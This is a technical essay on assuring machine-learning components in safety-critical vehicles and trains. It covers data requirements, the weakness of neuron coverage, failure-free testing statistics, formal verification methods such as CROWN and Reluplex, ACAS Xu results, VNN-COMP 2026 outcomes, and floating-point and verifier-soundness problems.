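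*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of what tests can miss. A network predicts a vehicle's stopping distance from temperature, humidity and precipitation. Testers try evenly spaced values, and the network operates safely at all but three of them. They may then need more data around those three points to find the exact conditions that lead to safety violations. Collecting that data is sensible, but an unsafe region lying entirely between two of the original test points would still go unnoticed.

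The developer must also explain in writing why each property captures the safety requirement behind it. For the braking network, a change of 0.01 represents an amount of speed or distance that an engineer can compare with the sensor's known error. For a camera network, a developer might prove that the answer for one picture stays the same if the pixel values change by less than 0.06. Hawkins and colleagues point out that a user learns very little from such a proof about how the network performs in rain. Properties are most useful when the inputs are a few physical quantities, as in the braking network.

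### Why "detect every pedestrian" is not a property

TR 5469 attributes the difficulty with this safety goal to the many forms a pedestrian can take. There is also a logical obstacle, because a property needs a stated set of inputs, and the inputs to a camera network are arrays of pixel values. "Detect every pedestrian" refers to all the arrays that show a pedestrian. Nobody can write down a rule that picks out exactly those arrays, since that rule would itself be a perfect pedestrian detector and make the network unnecessary.

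Engineers can still specify part of the goal. Spanfelner and colleagues argue that rules can capture a category like "pedestrian" only partially and that the specification also needs examples. *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262* (Radlak, Szczepankiewicz and colleagues, 2020) cites this argument in its proposal for fitting machine learning into the car industry's main safety standard. One usable rule is that people do not vanish, so if a detector loses a pedestrian for a few video frames, the system can assume that the person is still there.

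Hawkins and colleagues show how a team can turn a goal into measurable requirements. In their example, a car 50 metres from a crossing must identify the pedestrians on or near the crossing in their correct positions. The network must therefore draw a box around each pedestrian that is at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that contains the whole person. Further requirements might be to locate a feature to within 5 pixels, to identify any person in a defined area with an accuracy of at least 0.93, and to do so for any pose and across a defined range of lighting.

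These requirements use the words "pedestrian" and "person" as well as numbers, so a tester can apply them only to pictures in which somebody has already marked the people. The figure of 0.93 therefore describes the network's performance on a particular set of labelled pictures, and its value as safety evidence depends on that set. This is why AMLAS also includes four kinds of requirements for the data.

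| Data requirement | What it controls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | How closely the data match the intended use | Pictures come from cameras mounted as they will be on the vehicle |
| Completeness | Which conditions the data include | Pictures from all times of day, in sunlight, cloud, headlights and street lighting |
| Accuracy | How correct the labels are | Labels mark the part of each pedestrian closest to the road |
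| Balance | How often each kind of case occurs | Medical records include enough women as well as men |

The last example comes from a DeepMind model for detecting acute kidney failure, whose training data were 93.6% male. Labels can matter just as much. In a study that Hawkins and colleagues cite, three retinal specialists labelled the same cases in two ways, first by majority vote and then by adjudicating their disagreements. The same model made 30% fewer errors with the adjudicated labels. The labels act as the specification, so the specialists in effect corrected it by resolving their disagreements.

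The data must also match the operating domain, the conditions in which people may use the function. Boucault and colleagues call this the area of use. For a train, it might limit the speed, light and weather, and place duties on the operator and the maintainer. The safety demonstration must guarantee that nobody uses the system outside these limits. Once a team has written down the operating domain, it can check its data against each condition and exclude any condition for which it has no data.

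### What the substitution loses

Good data make a good model possible, but a team can meet every data requirement and still train a network that fails to detect people in wheelchairs. When that happens, nobody can trace the error to a faulty line of code or a missing rule.

The list of conditions is also only as complete as its writers' knowledge. Radlak and colleagues mention a catalogue of 1,470 individual hazards that could affect computer vision. A team that picked only ten conditions from it, with four settings each, would have 4¹⁰ combinations, more than a million, and could not collect pictures of them all.

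The most serious loss is that a requirement to detect every pedestrian becomes a requirement for an average detection rate. If wheelchair users make up 2% of the people in the test pictures, a detector that misses all of them can still find more than 93% of people. The team can set a separate requirement for wheelchair users, but only if somebody has thought of that group and collected enough pictures of it. Hawkins and colleagues make the related point that developers like machine learning partly because they don't have to specify everything, but they still have to state concretely what the system must do in rare events such as accidents.

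### Covering the code and covering the neurons

Testers of ordinary software use structural coverage, such as statement and branch coverage, to judge whether they have tested enough. For the most critical aircraft software, DO-178C also requires modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), where tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

The hand-written braking program contained the decision `v >= 0.8 and d <= 0.2`. A test with speed v = 0.9 and distance d = 0.1 makes it true. Changing only v to 0.3 makes it false, and so does changing only d to 0.7. These three tests achieve MC/DC, which needs at least n + 1 tests for a decision with n independent conditions, so a more complicated program takes more work to test.

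A network's program does not require this. The braking network needed two tests for branch coverage because the implementer had coded each maximum as a branch. If the implementer uses a built-in maximum instruction instead, the program contains no decisions. One inference (one run of the network on one input) then executes every statement, and branch coverage and MC/DC require no further tests. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) reports the same effect in much larger networks, where a single random input achieved 100% code coverage for most of the systems tested.

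The same input activated fewer than 10% of the neurons, the small multiply-and-add steps that make up a network. Pei and colleagues therefore proposed neuron coverage as a better measure. For a set of tests T and a threshold t, it is

$$\mathrm{NC}_t(T) = \frac{\text{number of neurons whose output exceeds } t \text{ in at least one test in } T}{\text{total number of neurons}}$$

With ReLU neurons and a threshold of zero, the tester only has to activate each neuron once. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) compares this to statement coverage.

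The braking network has two hidden neurons, h₁ = max(0, v − d) and h₂ = max(0, v + d − 1). Its output is y = h₁ − h₂. Suppose a tester tries two inputs.

| v | d | h₁ | h₂ | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first test switches both hidden neurons on, so it alone achieves 100% neuron coverage. The second switches both off, which neuron coverage does not require. Both outputs look reasonable, with moderate braking for a fast approach and none for a slow one.

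When v = 1 and d = 0.6, h₁ = 0.4 and h₂ = 0.6, so the network outputs −0.2. The train is approaching an obstacle at the highest speed on the scale, but this output is not a valid braking demand. The rest of the brake system might treat it as zero or, worse, as a command to accelerate. Monotonicity also fails, because a slower approach of v = 0.4 at the same distance gives a higher output of 0.

Neuron coverage misses the fault because it records only whether each neuron is on. Both neurons are on at v = 1, d = 0.6, as they were in the first test. But h₂ is now larger than h₁, which makes the output negative.

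A stricter measure could require a test for every combination of neurons being on or off. This would have exposed the fault, because the output is −h₂ whenever only h₂ is on. But a network with 300 ReLU neurons has up to 2³⁰⁰ such combinations, or about 10⁹⁰.

The network returns a negative demand for three eighths of all combinations of v and d. If ten tests are chosen uniformly at random over the whole range, the probability that all ten miss the fault is (5/8)¹⁰, or less than 1%.

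### Does neuron coverage predict fault finding?

The braking network shows that a network can have a gross fault despite full neuron coverage, but not how often this happens in practice. Early results for larger networks looked promising. The DeepXplore tool starts with an ordinary input, such as a picture of a road, and changes it step by step to activate neurons that earlier tests left inactive and to make several similar networks disagree, which suggests that at least one of them is wrong. Pei and colleagues applied it to 15 networks and found thousands of errors. One driving network correctly turned left in one picture but turned right, into the guardrail, when the picture was slightly darker.

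These finds are hard to credit to neuron coverage, since the tool also searched directly for disagreement. Pei and colleagues note that high neuron coverage alone may not trigger many errors. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) attributes the reported successes mainly to the search for adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network fail. Such examples turned up in almost every part of the space that the coverage measures divide up, so a search could find them whether or not it increased coverage.

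Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, tested the connection more directly. They took two standard methods for generating adversarial examples and added a term that rewards activity spread evenly over the neurons. They varied the weight of this term to produce 2,095 test suites of 100 pictures each, with different levels of neuron coverage. They calculated how coverage correlated with the share of pictures that fooled the network, for eight networks, both attack methods and four thresholds.

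Only two of the 64 results showed a strong positive correlation, both from the same network, and 33 showed a negative one. Higher coverage also tended to go with less natural pictures. Harel-Canada and colleagues conclude that increasing neuron coverage makes it harder to generate an effective test suite.

The results are better evidence that the relationship is unreliable than that coverage does harm. At thresholds above zero, the average correlations across the networks all lay between −0.08 and 0.09. Some of the negative results may also come from the experiment's design. The average attack success rate fell from 65% without the coverage term to 35% at its highest weight, but adding any second goal can make a search less effective at its first. Also, only successful attacks counted as defects in the experiment, while ordinary pictures that the network gets wrong matter at least as much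 to a railway.

Neuron coverage also depends on the chosen activation threshold. In the same study, the original pictures activated 86% of the neurons on average at a threshold of zero and 1% at 0.75. A developer who has to report high coverage could therefore get it by choosing a low threshold. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs came close to full neuron coverage, and adds that faulty behaviour in unusual cases still turned up after coverage had reached 100%.

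Later work has not supported the coverage measure. Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020), in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, studied whether networks improve when developers retrain them on tests that raise coverage. According to the summary in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), the networks did not improve accordingly, and the coverage-driven method was less effective than a standard attack.

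Yuan and colleagues (2023) tried to do without a threshold. Their metric, Neural Coverage, measures how widely neurons' outputs vary and how they vary together. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) shows that extra tests can lower the coverage. If two tests give a neuron the values 10 and −10, the variance is 100, but two further tests with the values 5 and −5 reduce it to 62.5. Yuan and colleagues avoid this by ignoring tests that don't raise the coverage, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the same test set, the coverage varied by up to 10.42%. Neural Coverage also has no maximum, so a tester can't use it to decide when to stop.

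Seeded faults may be a better way to judge a test set. Kim and colleagues used a tool that imitates common developer mistakes to create 101 faulty versions of an image classifier. The standard test set of 10,000 pictures exposed only 44 of them. Some of the rest may have been nearly harmless, but the result is a reason not to rely on a test set just because it is large. Kim and colleagues also report that nobody has yet assembled a comprehensive collection of real faults in neural networks, which would allow a fairer comparison of coverage measures. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reviews 89 studies and still lists the link between structural coverage and the aims of testing as an open challenge.

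On this evidence, an assessor should not accept neuron coverage as proof that testing is complete. It may still help find odd inputs to examine, and AMLAS lists DeepXplore results as possible verification evidence for roughly that reason. Measuring how much of the operating domain the tests cover seems more promising. Kim and colleagues mention one such measure, input distribution coverage, which counts combinations of features in the inputs and correlates strongly with fault detection. A team could also check its tests by hand against the light, weather and speeds listed in the operating domain.

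### How many tests without a failure

Boucault and colleagues find it hard to imagine a formal proof that a function like reading signals is accurate, and they assume that the safety argument will be partly statistical. They do not settle how many tests would be enough, though this number is simple to calculate under ideal conditions.

Suppose the function fails with probability p each time the train calls on it. The probability that n independent tests all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure probability is no higher than p, the tester needs enough successes that a function which did fail that often would have had at most a 5% chance of producing them:

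$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05, \qquad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

The approximation works for small p because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p. For p = 0.0001, the team needs about 30,000 tests without a failure. If one test fails and the team keeps the same function, the required number of tests rises to about 4.7/p. Repairing or retraining the function produces a new one, so the team should start counting again.

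The same rule applies to a function that runs continuously, with hours in place of tests. Showing that the dangerous failure rate is below 10⁻⁷ per hour, the upper limit for SIL 3 in IEC 61508, requires about 3 × 10⁷ hours without a failure, or some 3,400 years of nonstop running for a single train.

A thousand trains would need about three and a half years to collect the hours. They could do this in a shadow deployment, in which the network processes live data while another system controls the train. This is one of the better options, but a shadow trial of braking cannot reveal errors that build up around the control loop, because the network's commands do not affect the train's motion.

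### Independent and representative tests

The calculation assumes that the tests are independent. A camera that takes 25 pictures a second takes 30,000 in 20 minutes, but they all show much the same track in the same light, so they amount to far fewer than 30,000 independent tests.

The same assumption affects systems that combine several frames. Hawkins and colleagues describe a car that detects pedestrians by taking the majority result from a series of frames, because the network is not accurate enough on single frames. If the network is right 80% of the time and its errors are independent, a majority of five frames is right about 94% of the time. If low sun blinds the camera for all five frames, the errors are not independent and the vote doesn't help.

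The tests must also be representative, meaning that situations come up in testing as often as they will in service. The braking network fails in three eighths of cases if every combination of v and d is equally likely. On a line where the distance reading never exceeds 0.5, it never returns a negative demand, so its failure probability is zero. Testers on that line would see no failures however long they continued, but their result would not show that the network is safe on a line with longer sight distances.

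Even a representative sample can go out of date. Boucault and colleagues give three examples of causes: ageing sensors, a different windscreen tint in front of the camera, and a new type of housing for signal lamps.

A frozen network can have a failure probability, even though it always returns the same output for the same input, because the train's next inputs are uncertain. The network's faults are systematic, as CENELEC says of all software faults, but they can still appear at random moments.

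### The dispute over statistical evidence

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued that statistics cannot establish the very low failure rates such software needs. Testing would take far too long, and models that extrapolate from the faults found so far don't shorten it enough. They also rejected using several separately written programs to check each other, because nobody can show by experiment that the programs fail independently at such low rates. The objection seems at least as strong for neural networks, since two networks trained on the same pictures may well fail on the same inputs.

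Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. Part of their argument uses Bayesian statistics, in which an assessor starts with a degree of belief and updates it as evidence arrives. If the assessor initially treats all failure rates as equally plausible and then sees T hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another s hours is T/(T + s). After ten years without a failure, the chance of another ten is therefore one half. Littlewood and Strigini thought that combining test results with evidence about the design and development process would support stronger claims, but still not strong enough for the most demanding targets.

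Braband and Schäbe (2020), in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, give requirements of 3 × 10⁶ failure-free hours for SIL 1 and 3 × 10⁸ for SIL 4, and say that such quantities are hard to accumulate in practice. They still propose a statistical approach, which assigns part of IEC 61508's small allowance for dangerous random failures to the learned model's errors. For a SIL 1 function with a permitted failure probability of 0.1 per demand, half might go to the hardware and half to the model. The model's half must then cover both its estimated error rate and the chance that the estimate is wrong.

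Braband and Schäbe's worked example is a classifier that sorts objects into "left" and "right" by a single number. They assume that this number follows a normal distribution within each group, which lets them calculate the error rate from a sample. Without that assumption, the approach quickly runs into difficulty. They pose a research challenge about points on a flat surface that belong to two classes and were generated by an unknown process. This problem has only two dimensions, compared with millions for a camera picture. They ask which assumptions would let an engineer make a safety argument for any classifier of these points, and how anyone could check those assumptions.

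A reply to all these objections is that testing need not carry the whole argument. Suppose an assessor is already 90% sure, from proofs and reviews, that a function has no dangerous faults at all. To be cautious, the assessor assumes that the function otherwise fails with a probability just above the permitted p. After n successful tests, the remaining doubt is

$$\frac{0.1\,(1-p)^n}{0.9 + 0.1\,(1-p)^n}$$

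which falls to 5% when n is about 0.75/p, a quarter of the original number. For a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, this is still about 850 years for one train, but a fleet of a thousand could manage it in less than a year. If the assessor starts only 50% sure, the saving almost disappears, and the function needs about 2.9/p tests.

How much testing a team can save therefore depends on what it already knows about the function. For a network with a few physical inputs, proofs of the important properties could justify high confidence before testing. Nobody could reasonably be 90% sure beforehand that a pedestrian detector has no dangerous faults, so its developers would need almost all of the failure-free testing or a less demanding safety target.

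## Proving properties of the learned parameters

If a network has a few physical inputs, engineers can often prove its properties, which is better than only testing them. They give the frozen network and a property to a program called a verifier, which either returns a proof or a counterexample (an input that violates the property), or runs out of time. A verifier is sound if every property it reports as proved is true, and complete if it can prove or disprove any property given enough time.

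The braking network is small enough to verify by hand. It computes y = h₁ − h₂, where h₁ = max(0, v − d) and h₂ = max(0, v + d − 1). The requirement is y ≥ 0.5 for v from 0.8 to 1 and d from 0 to 0.2.

### Bounding the output

The simplest method, interval bound propagation, puts whole ranges through the network instead of single numbers:

$$v-d \in [0.6,\,1] \;\Rightarrow\; h_1 \in [0.6,\,1]$$
$$v+d-1 \in [-0.2,\,0.2] \;\Rightarrow\; h_2 \in [0,\,0.2]$$
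$$y = h_1-h_2 \in [0.6-0.2,\; 1-0] = [0.4,\,1]$$

This guarantees only y ≥ 0.4, so it neither proves nor refutes the requirement. The 0.4 combines the smallest h₁, which needs v = 0.8, with the largest h₂, which needs v = 1. A train can't travel at both speeds at once, but the intervals omit the fact that h₁ and h₂ depend on the same v.

Linear bounds keep that connection. The method known as CROWN encloses each ReLU between two straight lines, so that every bound remains a formula in v and d. Here v − d is always positive, so h₁ is exactly v − d. The other sum, z = v + d − 1, can have either sign. For a sum between a negative lower limit l and a positive upper limit u, the line through the ReLU's two end points lies above it everywhere in between:

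$$\max(0,z) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l}$$

With l = −0.2 and u = 0.2 this gives h₂ ≤ 0.5z + 0.1 = 0.5v + 0.5d − 0.4, and therefore

$$y \;\ge\; (v-d)-(0.5v+0.5d-0.4) \;=\; 0.5v-1.5d+0.4.$$

The right-hand side is smallest at v = 0.8 and d = 0.2, where it equals 0.5. Linear bounds therefore prove the requirement, but with no margin. They could not prove a requirement of y ≥ 0.55, although the network meets that too.

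### Splitting into cases

To find the true minimum, the verifier can consider the two signs of v + d − 1 separately.

- If v + d ≤ 1, then h₂ = 0 and y = v − d, which is at least 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.
- If v + d ≥ 1, then h₂ = v + d − 1 and y = 1 − 2d, which is at least 1 − 0.4 = 0.6.

The demand is never below 0.6, so the requirement holds with a margin of 0.1.

Larger networks need the same step many times, in a procedure called branch and bound. The verifier calculates bounds, picks a ReLU whose input could still be positive or negative, splits the problem into those two cases and calculates tighter bounds for each. It drops every case whose bound meets the requirement and continues with the rest. If the network has few inputs, the verifier can split the input ranges instead. For the braking network, interval bounds are sufficient after two such splits. The first split, at d = 0.1, gives y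 ≥ 0.6 for d up to 0.1. For larger d, splitting the speed range at 0.9 gives y ≥ 0.5.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes how α,β-CROWN, the winning verifier, combines these ideas. The lower line under each undecided ReLU can have any slope from 0 to 1, and the α part adjusts these slopes to make the final bound as tight as possible. The β part includes the case splits when computing the bounds. Graphics processors work on many cases in parallel.

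### Exact search with a solver

Engineers can also give the whole problem to a mixed-integer programming solver, which optimises a quantity under linear inequalities when some variables must be whole numbers. Each undecided ReLU gets a variable b that is either 0 or 1. For h₂, with z = v + d − 1, the inequalities are

$$h_2 \ge 0, \qquad h_2 \ge z, \qquad h_2 \le 0.2\,b, \qquad h_2 \le z+0.2\,(1-b).$$

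Setting b = 0 forces h₂ to be 0 and z to be at most 0. Setting b = 1 forces h₂ to equal z. The solver minimises h₁ − h₂ over both choices and returns 0.6. The α,β-CROWN team still uses this formulation for smaller networks.

The third approach uses an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, which decides whether any values satisfy a set of logical and arithmetic conditions. The engineer asks the solver to find a violation, in this case some v and d in the region with y < 0.5. If the solver shows that none exists, the property holds. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) points out that, apart from its ReLUs, a network consists of linear conditions, which standard algorithms handle easily. But each ReLU adds an either-or choice, so n ReLUs can produce 2ⁿ separate problems.

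Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, postpone most of these choices. Their algorithm treats the input and output of a ReLU as separate variables that temporarily need not match the ReLU function. On the braking network it might try v = 0.8, d = 0.2, h₁ = 0.6 and h₂ = 0.15, which gives y = 0.45. These values satisfy all the linear conditions, but h₂ should be 0, because v + d − 1 is 0. Correcting h₂ raises y to 0.6, which is no longer a violation, so the algorithm adjusts something else. It splits on the sign of a ReLU's input only after repairing that ReLU five times. In the larger networks they studied, splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs often settled all the others.

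### Why the exact problem is NP-complete

Katz and colleagues also prove that no such trick is likely to work on every network. They turn any instance of 3-SAT, a hard logic puzzle, into a question about a ReLU network. A 3-SAT puzzle has variables that are true or false and a list of clauses such as "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃". The task is to decide whether some choice of values makes every clause true.

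With 1 for true and 0 for false, one ReLU can evaluate that clause:

$$c = 1-\max\bigl(0,\; 1-(x_1+x_2+(1-x_3))\bigr)$$

The result for each clause is 1 if at least one of its three parts is true and 0 otherwise. The network adds the results for all n clauses, and the verifier must decide whether the total can reach n. If it can, the puzzle has a solution.

A network's inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, which the puzzle does not allow. One more ReLU per variable deals with this by computing x − max(0, 2x − 1), which is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between. The property then requires this to be zero. (The expression that Katz and colleagues print for this step would also let x = 0.5 through, but the theorem survives the repair.)

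Deciding whether a ReLU network can violate a given property is NP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed violation quickly by running the network on it, but a method that decided the question quickly for every ReLU network would also yield fast solutions to 3-SAT and thousands of other problems for which nobody has found a fast method.

This result concerns the worst case, so a particular network may still be easy to verify. The 2026 competition included 100 networks that encode 3-SAT problems with up to 100 variables, and four verifiers solved them all. But a developer can't assume that their network will be easy, so the safety plan should include a fallback in case the verifier runs out of time.

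### Collision avoidance for unmanned aircraft

Reluplex became known for its results on the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance system. The system's developers had calculated the best manoeuvre for each situation in advance and stored the results in a table of more than 2 gigabytes. They were concerned that the table was too large for certified aircraft hardware, so they trained networks to reproduce it. The prototype has 45 networks, which together take up less than 3 megabytes.

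Each network has 300 ReLUs in six layers and about 13,000 parameters. Its five inputs are the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The system chooses among the 45 networks based on the previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation. The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict", a weak left or right turn (1.5 degrees per second), and a strong left or right turn (3 degrees per second). The system selects the advice with the lowest score.

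Developers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues considered this not enough for networks with continuous inputs. They checked ten properties instead.

| Property | Networks checked | Outcome | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. For a distant, much slower intruder, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 110 hours |
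| 2. In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | 36 | 1 proved, 35 refuted | 23 hours |
| 3 and 4. With an intruder directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" | 42 each | All proved | 8 and 3.5 hours |
| 5. With an intruder near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| 7. With a large vertical separation, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out | |
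| 8. With a large vertical separation after "weak left", the advice is "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | Refuted | 11 hours |
| 6, 9 and 10. The advice is consistent within a particular region | 1 each | All proved | 50, 28 and 5.5 hours |

Reluplex proved 130 of the 171 combinations of network and property, refuted 36 and ran out of time on five. Katz and colleagues also tried five general-purpose solvers on eight simpler questions, with a limit of four hours per question. None of these solvers answered more than three, while Reluplex answered all eight, taking at most 93 seconds on each.

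The counterexample to property 8 exposed a real fault. The network disagreed with the table, as simulations had already suggested, and the developers planned to retrain it. The 35 failures of property 2 occurred because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice, even when the intruder is far away. The developers decided that this was acceptable. They may well have been right, but they judged the requirement after seeing the result, so an assessor would want their reasons in writing.

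Each of the ten properties concerns a single piece of advice, and none states that the two aircraft will stay apart. Whether they do depends on successive pieces of advice and on how both aircraft move. Katz and colleagues suggest combining their method with an analysis of that motion.

### What verifiers could do in 2026

The ACAS Xu properties have since become a standard benchmark of 186 cases. In the 2026 competition, three verifiers resolved every case, proving 139 and refuting 47. The time limit was just under two minutes per case, and α,β-CROWN typically took about two seconds.

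*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 16 benchmarks in the competition's main track. A year later there were 11 teams and 24 benchmarks. α,β-CROWN answered 94% of the 3,373 questions in the 2026 main track, but that average covers very different tasks.

| Networks | Parameters | Questions | Answered by α,β-CROWN |
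|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000 to 4,000 | 12 | 100% |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 100% |
| Remaining life of aircraft components | 60,000 to 262,000 | 62 | 100% |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 61.5% |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 45 | 80% |
| Photographs in 100 categories | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 80% |
| Photographs, VGGNet-16 | 138 million | 18 | 100% |

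Difficulty depends on more than size. The largest network has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the transformers, yet α,β-CROWN resolved every question about it. Some of those questions allow only one pixel to change, which probably means that the inputs to most of the ReLUs cannot change sign. The percentages also depend on which questions were included, because the designers of several image benchmarks removed the easy ones.

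The traffic sign result is the most relevant one for anyone planning a camera that reads railway signals. The verifiers' 36 answers were all counterexamples, and they proved no properties of these networks. The networks' parameters are restricted mainly to +1 and −1, so other designs may do better.

Most questions about images concern robustness, meaning that small changes to a picture must not change its category. The other benchmarks cover properties such as limits on outputs, monotonicity and the physical constraints of a power grid. Monotonicity is harder to state because it compares the network's outputs for two inputs, and the verifier has to analyse two copies of the network at once. The competition's new file format allows this. One of the first benchmarks to use it contains 50 questions about ACAS Xu, labelled as monotonicity, and four verifiers found a counterexample to every one.

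A few benchmarks cover feedback control. In one, verifiers must determine whether a learned controller will return a simulated drone to a steady state from anywhere in a given region. Only α,β-CROWN and one other verifier solved all 80 problems. The benchmark models the drone's motion with a second small network that approximates the physics, so a proof applies to a real drone only as far as that approximation is accurate.

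### Rounding errors

Most proofs of this kind assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. In double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Rounding can affect both the verifier's calculations and the network's outputs when it runs.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that floating-point error can invalidate verification results in practice. They took a trained network and a complete verifier and searched efficiently for inputs that contradicted the verifier's results. They also constructed networks for which an incomplete verifier gave wrong results. Their counterexamples for the trained network started from synthetic inputs. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) showed that real data can be affected too, by finding a violation within the supposedly proven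 range around an unaltered test image.

A verifier can guard against its own rounding errors by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that the calculated range always contains the exact one. The developers of PyRAT, which came third in 2026, say it is sound in this respect when it runs on an ordinary processor. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, argue that this is still insufficient, because the deployed network does its own rounding and may return a value outside a range that correctly encloses the exact output. They built networks that detect the order and precision of the arithmetic and change their behaviour in response, and these networks misled every verifier they tested. They also argue that guaranteeing the rounded output is much harder computationally than guaranteeing the exact one.

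These networks were deliberate sabotage, which is a serious concern if a developer obtains a network from someone else. A developer who trains the network in-house mainly has to worry about ordinary rounding, and a margin helps with that. The braking network's true minimum is 0.6, and double-precision rounding in so short a calculation changes the output by far less than a billionth. The proof by linear bounds has no such margin because it arrives at exactly 0.5. It is therefore sensible to prove a property slightly stricter than the requirement, by more than a calculated limit on the rounding error. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) is an example of continuing research on such limits. The developer also must ensure that the code on the target computer implements the network that the verifier analysed.

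Rounding also makes counterexamples harder to check. Earlier competitions accepted a counterexample that violated a property only within a small tolerance, so one verifier could prove the property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. In 2026 Ladner and colleagues stopped applying a tolerance to the inputs. A counterexample that works only with a small tolerance on the output no longer counts against a verifier that reported a proof. They concede that the verdict on a borderline case still depends on the software that runs the network.

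### Faulty verifiers and checkable proofs

A verifier can also contain bugs. Eight of the 13 tools in the 2026 main track returned at least one incorrect result. Agate, an early prototype, returned 955, NeuralSAT returned 94, and α,β-CROWN returned one. Agate's developer attributes part of its poor performance to a last-minute bug that produced invalid counterexamples.

These counts combine invalid counterexamples with false proofs, which are far more dangerous. Anyone can check a supposed counterexample by running the network on it, but a verifier that wrongly reports a proof may give no output that can be checked this way.

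The organisers can detect a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample or they already know the answer. This check is weak on the transformer benchmark, whose designers removed most of the questions with known counterexamples and warn that it may not reveal unsound verifiers. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 questions in that benchmark, while no other tool reported more than 123. ACT may be better at this type of network, but it also returned ten incorrect results on other benchmarks, and which of its transformer proofs are valid cannot be determined from the scores.

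Some benchmarks are designed to catch such errors. SoundnessBench contains counterexamples hidden where the usual search methods are unlikely to find them. The α,β-CROWN team proposed this benchmark, and their own tool's only incorrect result was on it. The 3-SAT networks serve the same purpose, since their designer knows which puzzles have solutions.

Passing these tests makes a verifier more credible, but it is better to have the verifier write out each proof in a form that a separate program can check. The proof for the braking network has only the two cases above, so a reviewer can check it on paper. Reluplex needed about 1.5 million splits to prove property 1 for 41 networks, or roughly 37,000 per network, which is too many for a person to check. A checking program would still be much simpler than the verifier, because it only has to confirm that the cases cover the whole region and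 that the bound in each case is correct.

Katz and colleagues already planned to produce such proofs in 2017. Nine years later, Ladner and colleagues describe requiring them in the competition as a longer-term goal, although research on generating them is growing. Proofs may become more necessary as AI programming assistants speed up tool development. The tool in second place, Vibecheck, answered 92% of the questions without an incorrect result, and its developers created it in two months with one such assistant, Claude Code. Reviewing such a tool conventionally could take longer than writing it did. If an independent program checks every proof, the assessor can concentrate on that program. This would also fit EASA's view of tools whose output is independently verified.

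### Proofs that cover only small neighbourhoods

Most robustness proofs show that a network gives the same answer for every input whose components each differ from those of a known input x by at most a distance δ. Katz and colleagues tried this for five points on one ACAS Xu network. Three points were robust at δ = 0.1, the largest distance they tried. The other two had counterexamples at 0.05 but none at 0.025. Proofs also took longer as δ increased, going from six seconds at δ = 0.01 to about four hours at δ = 0.1 for one point.

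Such a proof does not cover inputs further away. If a model has two inputs that each range from 0 to 1, engineers could cover the whole range with 2,500 boxes that each extend 0.01 on either side of a central point. Five inputs would need 50⁵ boxes, or about 300 million. A colour picture of only 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, so nobody could cover all possible pictures this way, and the next picture from a camera will almost certainly lie outside every neighbourhood that engineers have checked.

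Developers can train networks to make robustness easier to prove, but the networks become less accurate. In figures from Ladner and colleagues for image classifiers with ten categories, one network classified 84% of the test pictures correctly when the permitted change was 2/255 of the full pixel range, and α,β-CROWN proved that the answer was both correct and robust for 66%. For a change of 8/255, the figures for the same type of network were 57% and 35%. Both sets of results are probably too low for a safety function to depend on. The permitted changes can also be extremely small in physical terms, as in one benchmark for indoor robots that moves the camera by about a hundredth of a millimetre.

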